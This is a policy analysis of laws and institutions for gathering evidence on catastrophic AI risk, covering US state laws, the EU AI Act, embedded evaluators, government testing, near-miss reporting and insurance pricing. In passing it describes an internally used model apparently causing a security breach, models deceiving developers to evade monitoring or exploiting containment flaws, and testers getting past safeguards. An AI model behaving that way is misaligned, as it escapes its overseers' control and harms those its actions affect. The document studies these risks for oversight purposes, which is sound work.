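*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, describes the precautionary principle as shifting the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, and their principle rules out restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing laws. He also defends using precedents that they dismiss, such as the extinctions that humans have caused, to estimate the risk.

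When evidence is weak, whoever has to supply the proof will usually lose. A government can avoid giving either side that advantage by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If $W$ is the cost of acting needlessly and $M$ is the cost of failing to act when the danger is real, it should act when its confidence in the danger is above

$$\frac{W}{W + M}$$

In the example, buying the safeguard when it isn't needed wastes $1.5 billion a year, and failing to buy it when the chance is 1% costs $3 billion. The government should buy it if it is more than one-third sure that the chance is 1%. Waiting until it was 95% sure would make sense only if buying the safeguard needlessly cost 19 times as much as failing to buy it when it was needed.

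The same calculation gives a much lower bar for a reporting rule. If the rule would waste $10 million a year when the danger is small and save $300 million when it is large, about 3% confidence that the danger is large is enough to justify it. A needless pause lasting years could do enormous harm, and so could failing to pause when the danger is large. Nobody has good estimates of either harm, so the calculation can't yet show whether Amodei or Lifland is right.

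## Laws that require developers to produce evidence

Three US states and the EU have passed process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend. These rules require the largest AI developers to write down how they assess catastrophic risk, send some of the results to a regulator and report certain incidents. Assessors will learn facts that companies used to keep private, but the rules will help them much less in comparing one company's models with another's, because each company still chooses its own tests.

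### California

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 followed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would be exempt from most of them.

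According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, checks whether a model has crossed them, and uses outside evaluators. The developer can still weaken its thresholds, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

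A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This fills a gap, because unreleased models can also cause harm, as when a model that OpenAI was using only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But the law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment has to be, so a developer that investigates less will have less to report.

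Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
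- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a hostile state stole the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until somebody was hurt. The theft itself would matter to an assessor, because thieves can remove a model's safeguards.

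The Hugging Face breach might not qualify either. It apparently injured nobody, so it would have to fit the last item. A model that deceived OpenAI's monitors could fit, but one that just found and used a flaw in its containment might not.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its first version was broader than California's SB 53. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique from January, lists unauthorised access among the incidents that developers would have had to report. An amendment in March rewrote the act to follow SB 53 much more closely, with the same four kinds of incident.

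California's and New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. California asks how a developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A regulator could reasonably use New York's wording to reject a vague framework.

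The reporting rules differ more clearly. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under California's rule, a company that mistook misaligned behaviour for an ordinary security problem could argue that it had not yet discovered anything reportable, an argument that New York's wording makes harder.

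A short reporting deadline helps the emergency services more than assessors. A report on the Hugging Face breach filed within three days would probably have given the wrong cause. Both states let developers amend a report but don't require them to, so a mistaken explanation could stay in the official record.

New York also has a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office has to agree to a developer's schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to tell the state its schedule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It might use this power to make companies' reports more alike, which would help assessors more than the shorter deadline would.

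Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported in September that the office had just hired its first full-time employee. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

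The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

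An auditor could find out that a company never ran a test it described, which nobody outside the company can do now. But the audit checks whether the company complies with the act, including whether it follows its own framework, not whether the risk is low. Suppose one developer promises to give each model a short written test in biology, and another promises an eight-week laboratory trial. If both keep their promises, both pass the audit, although the second has much better evidence.

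The second developer is also more likely to fail. All three states can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, so a developer that promises less takes a smaller legal risk. A minimum standard for the tests would reduce the incentive to promise less, but none of the three laws sets one.

### The European Union

By default, the strictest rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

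Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025. The Code requires more of the work of risk assessment than the state laws do. A company that signs it agrees to model how its AI could cause severe harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. The company must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code's list of serious incidents is wider than California's and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Deadlines for first reporting an incident range from two to 15 days.

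The estimates must use methods that are at least "state of the art". This wording lets the requirement improve as the science does. But experts don't agree on which methods qualify, so two companies could follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare. One might use a risk model like SaferAI's and report a distribution of yearly losses, while the other might ask a few employees to place each risk in a band from low to high.

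The AI Office can address this by questioning developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion at the 3% rate, while none of the three states could fine it more than $1 million for a first violation.

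The office used these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU also seems to have depended on voluntary disclosure to learn of the year's most important incident, the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

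### Proposals in the US Congress

No federal law yet requires this kind of evidence. The most ambitious proposal for collecting it is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would make the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model until they had complied. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day.

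The department would estimate how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". It would run standardised tests on every developer's models, which makes the bill the only one of these measures designed to produce directly comparable results. The tests would also have to be at least as good at getting around safeguards as real attackers, which answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's criticism of company tests. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would use the findings to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight.

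The definition of an incident would make some of this data uninformative. The definition includes attempts, so the department would not have to wait for harm to occur. But it also counts any behaviour contrary to the system's instructions as a form of "loss of control". A chatbot that replies in English after someone asks for French would meet that definition, so nearly every model would have a probability of an incident close to 100%. The department would have to separate trivial incidents from dangerous ones for its figures to be useful. The public might not see those figures, since much of the testing would be classified.

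LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), shows no progress since the bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on the same day. A longer draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes an evaluation programme under the same name.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web, reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Few kinds of evidence available to assessors today could meet that standard. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision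 was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027. A later federal law could also reduce the evidence that states collect. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of their own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, but this condition would not help if Congress overrode the entire Illinois law.

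| Measure | Who it covers | Main evidence | Incident reports | Gap it could fill | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above $10^{25}$ operations, by default | Risk models and estimates, sent to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | Companies' unpublished estimates of risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties require revenue over $500 million | Public frameworks and test summaries; confidential summaries on internal use | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Risks from unreleased models | In force since January 2026 |
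| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with more detailed frameworks | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Early notice of incidents | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | Whether companies do what they say | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
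| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above $10^{26}$ operations, at any revenue | Government tests; code, data and weights on request | None required | Results of the same tests on every model | Not passed |

### How much of this data can be compared

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's as yet another unique one. For an assessor, Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more accurate on definitions, because all three states describe catastrophic risk in the same way and use the same four kinds of incident. The EU's categories differ, so an event could be reportable under EU law but not under California's.

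Shared definitions don't make the test results comparable if companies set different thresholds. Suppose one company adds safeguards if a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, and another does so only if the chance rises tenfold. Each reports that its new model is below its own threshold. A reader learns that the first model raises the chance less than twofold and the second less than tenfold, but can't tell which model is more dangerous.

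A common method would also make it much easier for assessors to combine small studies. Active Site's trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of novices' success rate from 6% to 12%. If five companies each ran a trial of that size with the same tasks and the same kind of control group, the combined trials would have about 380 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect that difference.

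Illinois will require the summaries to be machine-readable. This will make it easier to collect hundreds of scores, but scores on different tests will still measure different things.

Incident reports will be scarce because most of the laws define an incident as something that causes harm. For the power-grid agent, a law that covered only long blackouts would not require developers to report dangerous commands that a safeguard stopped, though these near misses are far more common.

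Few people will see even the reports that companies file. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The states will publish only anonymised, combined information, beginning on January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois. California has therefore not yet published figures for the incidents that developers reported to it in 2026.

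Once states release their incident figures, the figures may be hard to add up. If California reports four incidents and New York reports five for the same period, the total could be anywhere from five to nine, because a company may have reported the same incident to both. Anonymising reports from a handful of companies may also mean removing details that would identify the model, which assessors often need. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would let officials, though not necessarily the public, remove the duplicates.

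The public documents from 2026 are more useful so far. SB 53 lets companies publish the required test summaries in the system cards that many of them release with new models. It is hard to say how much the law has added, though, because the leading companies were already publishing frameworks and system cards. The legislature acknowledged this practice in its findings and justified the law on the grounds that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. The clearest gains should therefore come from companies that used to publish little, and from the confidential summaries on internal use.

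### Objections

The costs fall mostly on companies that can afford them. If an audit and the other reports cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of revenue for a large developer as the state laws define it, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Because the laws spare smaller companies most of these costs, they also produce less evidence about those companies' models. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and the state may then need further legislation.

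Illinois legislators also worried that there might not be enough qualified auditors. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that small specialist firms already exist and that the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply is more convincing for checking whether a company followed its procedures, which accountants do all the time, than for judging whether a test brought out a model's full skill. Legislators also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028, giving auditors another year to learn.

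Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish trade secrets or descriptions of a model's dangerous skills, so all three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and it may want to hide the results an assessor most needs. Illinois handles this best because an outsider reads the full text, though the act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

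Burgher Gray objects that the tests predict little. The firm argues that testers can't reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model, so companies may end up documenting procedures that have little to do with catastrophes, which it calls "compliance theater". The evaluation gap shows that this criticism of the tests is fair. It is a weaker argument against keeping records, because researchers can find out how well a test predicts harm only if someone recorded the results before the harm occurred. A regulator would have to compare those results with later harm, and none of the three state laws explicitly requires this.

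Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that uses structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risk. These assessments are compatible, since a law can produce useful evidence and still do little to reduce the danger.

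The hardest objection to answer is that it is too early to require a particular method. If a legislature had chosen a standard test in 2024, models might by now solve nearly all of it, and companies would still have to report the scores. A bad standard can also draw effort away from better tests. The EU avoids these problems by leaving the method open, and the states by leaving nearly everything open, so their data will be very hard to compare.

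Regulators could standardise how companies report their tests before standardising the tests themselves. For each dangerous skill tested, a company would state which tasks it used, how many attempts the model had, which tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were on, and how well people did without AI. Assessors could then at least see why two results differ. Regulators could also add a small set of tasks common to all companies and replace them every year, so that no test stayed in use long after models had mastered it.

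## Outside access, shared reporting and insurance pricing

Even with a standard reporting form, each developer would still decide how hard to look for problems. Outsiders can find out what a company has missed or left out only if they can see its unreleased models and raw results, and talk to the people who argued about them. Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow some of this access in 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

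An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for another organisation, ideally with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which was too late to catch anything like the Hugging Face incident. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

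In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work under these terms. The six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

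Anthropic compares the arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is a bit generous, because METR is there by invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

OpenAI named four assessors for its pilot in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

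Two of the assessors have described their tasks in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | How large are the risks from Anthropic's models? |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control? |
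| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? |

Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A finding of no subversion means little to readers who don't know where the evaluators were allowed to look.

### What access has produced so far

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems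 or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The evaluators have disagreed with their host. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from its models automating research was low. METR would probably have rejected the argument on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

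Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, even on safety grounds, but it means readers mostly get METR's expert judgement about the data it saw rather than the data itself.

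Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a serious problem at this stage. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so an auditor would have little to check against. Researchers have to develop those methods first, and they can't do that if they see only conclusions.

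An earlier exercise came closer to what Cotra wants. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Having one evaluator ask the same questions at all four companies also makes the answers easier to compare, which the state laws fail to do.

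Money could compromise the evaluators too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of the company's models. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and pays it for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies would pay into a pooled fund and an independent body would assign the evaluators, so an evaluator who found something alarming would not risk losing a client.

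### Protecting people who report problems

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

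Nobody can tell from these statements who is right. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say much less than the rules allow. An evaluator would then hear less and might not notice. OpenAI's November agreements include a protocol for discussions with employees, and it would help if that protocol stated exactly what employees may tell an assessor.

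California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who goes to one first may have to rely on other laws.

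An outside researcher who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a toxin, in order to report the flaw, may break the same terms of service as a criminal would. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could decide who gets protected access. This would reduce the risk and also stop a company from excluding its critics.

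### Government testing

Governments can test models without depending on a developer for income, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do this.

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers also got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time this took rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Such measurements are very useful for risk models. Without them, SaferAI had to assume that attackers could always get past the safeguards. However, the models in the report are now several generations old.

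CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is a US agency with an obvious political interest in finding Chinese models less secure, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test, so readers don't have to rely on the agency's impartiality. Outsiders can't repeat most government tests of American companies' unreleased models.

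### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach to the airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people can report mistakes without sending them to the agency that could punish them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, agrees not to penalise someone who reports a violation within ten days, if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The system has received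 more than two million reports.

A shared reporting system for AI could collect the near misses that most mandatory reporting laws leave out. If one company's model found a new way to disable its monitor, other companies could check their own monitors for the same weakness before their models exploited it.

Some of what makes the aviation system work would be hard to copy. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licences and would instead need protection from their employers. There are also so many flights that a report without names is hard to trace, whereas perhaps only five companies do very large training runs, so an engineer who described an unusual failure in one would be easier to identify. Voluntary reports also can't show how often a problem occurs. If reports of models evading their monitors doubled, the models might be doing it more often or engineers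 might be more willing to report it. The reports would therefore be more useful for finding branches missing from a fault tree than for estimating their probabilities.

### Who gets to see the details

A full report of a dangerous flaw can show readers how to exploit it. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For example, after a trial of AI help with virus production, the public might see the success rates and the number of participants, vetted researchers might see the exact tasks, and a government institute might see the conversations in which the model gave dangerous advice.

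Jackson and colleagues also want independent evaluation, and institutions that maintain and update risk models. They think the question of who builds and checks a risk model can't be separated from the technical questions. This seems right, because publishing a research paper like SaferAI's doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping its estimates up to date.

Companies may put embarrassing facts in the most secret tier. One remedy is to let the outside evaluator decide which tier each fact belongs in and allow the company to appeal. Anthropic makes this decision itself. METR at least negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and every tiered system should probably include that right.

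### Pricing disasters that have not happened

All of these institutions collect evidence about things that have already happened, in a laboratory or in the world. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to study disasters that haven't happened. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require similar estimates for the most severe AI risks.

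The terrorism exercise gives insurers very specific scenarios. *Dark Speculation*, a paper Carpenter wrote with three colleagues, quotes one in which a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. A light wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer has to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers in that zone.

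*Dark Speculation* proposes a procedure for assessing catastrophic risks from AI. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios. Insurance underwriters, who normally decide what to charge for a policy, then estimate each scenario's probability and losses. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process as they learn more.

The formal model starts from a standard insurance equation. If $N(t)$ is the number of disasters up to time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from each, the total loss is

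$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

If disasters happen at a constant average rate $\lambda$ and their size doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected total is

$$E[X(t)] = \lambda \, t \, E[Z]$$

*Dark Speculation* then divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues call an estimate based only on past disasters the naïve baseline, and compare it with an estimate that also counts imagined disasters. The figures in this comparison are invented.

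| Kind of disaster | Yearly rate | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already seen: thefts with AI help | 10 | $20 million | $200 million |
| Imagined: an AI-run attack that closes several ports | 0.01 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Not yet imagined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The estimate based on historical data alone is $200 million a year, and adding the port attack raises it to $700 million. Each round of speculation can move something out of the last row, although the row never becomes empty.

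The procedure can also lower an estimate. Underwriters who trace the port attack in detail might find that most ports could return to manual work within two days, which would cut the loss to $5 billion and the expected yearly loss to $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect this discipline to reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency.

### Is the price evidence?

In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off (the damage $x$, in Kaplan and Garrick's terms), but not how likely that is (the probability $p$). Although the bomb is imaginary, their estimate of $x$ is evidence because it draws on real records of which buildings they insure and what those buildings would cost to replace. A similar exercise for a cyberattack could show that thousands of companies depend on the same software supplier, which no single company could see from its own records.

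Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability $p$, so asking them for it is another expert elicitation. They know a lot about losses but perhaps not much about AI, and for loss of control they may know little about the losses either.

Vivid scenarios can also distort probability estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group for the chance of a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and another for the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet people gave it 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for the first. *Dark Speculation* favours "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and possible remedies, so the probabilities assigned to them could be inflated in the same way. Carpenter and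 colleagues recommend keeping the writers separate from the underwriters. This stops people from pricing their own scenarios, but the underwriters still read them and may be swayed by the detail.

Underwriters would make the opposite error, and set the total far too low, if they priced only the exact attack described. A bomb at that exact corner and hour has almost no chance of happening, but the scenario represents a whole family of attacks.

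Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance. Insurers might assess risks more carefully because their own capital would be at stake. This should work well for moderate losses, but an insurer can't lose more than it has, even if the disaster is human extinction. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers a developer whose model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has little reason to care about the other 99%.

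Insurers also add a margin to their premiums for holding capital against rare, enormous claims, so a premium alone doesn't show how likely they think a loss is. A $600 million premium for the port attack might reflect a 1% chance and a large margin, or a higher chance and a small one. A government that wants evidence should therefore ask for the probability, the loss and the margin separately.

Treasury officials could test the judgement part on smaller events by having underwriters price 200 possible AI incidents for the coming year, such as a day-long failure of a major AI provider. If the underwriters gave each a 5% chance and 40 happened instead of about ten, nobody should rely on their figures for catastrophes. Accurate estimates would be encouraging but wouldn't prove much about the rarest events.

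### Panels that put the evidence together

A government can't read every trial, audit and incident report, so the people who summarise them have considerable influence. Climate science has the oldest large arrangement for this, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. AI now has two international bodies. Bengio and colleagues write the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, over US objections.

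| Body | Who does the work | Who controls the text | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Scientists write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | A full assessment every five to eight years |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | The experts | Yearly so far |
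| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The panel | Yearly |

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later but also lets them remove what they dislike. In 2014, they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of a report on reducing emissions, although the figures stayed in the full report. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report have full discretion over its content, which protects it from this kind of editing but gives governments less reason to feel bound by it. Expert discretion seems better for a technology that changes this quickly, since negotiating every line among nearly 200 governments would also take time.

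The AI bodies could usefully borrow the IPCC's language for uncertainty. The IPCC reports the likelihood of a finding separately from confidence in it, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The two scales serve much the same purpose as Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, and thousands of scientists have already used them.

Commercial pressure is harder to guard against in AI than in climate science. Climatologists can measure the atmosphere themselves, so oil companies can't withhold that data. Much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies under study, which also employ or fund many of the people who understand it best. The UN panel allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation, which prevents one company from dominating the membership but not from withholding data. A panel could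 ask companies to let a few of its members read the unredacted evidence, and then mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see.
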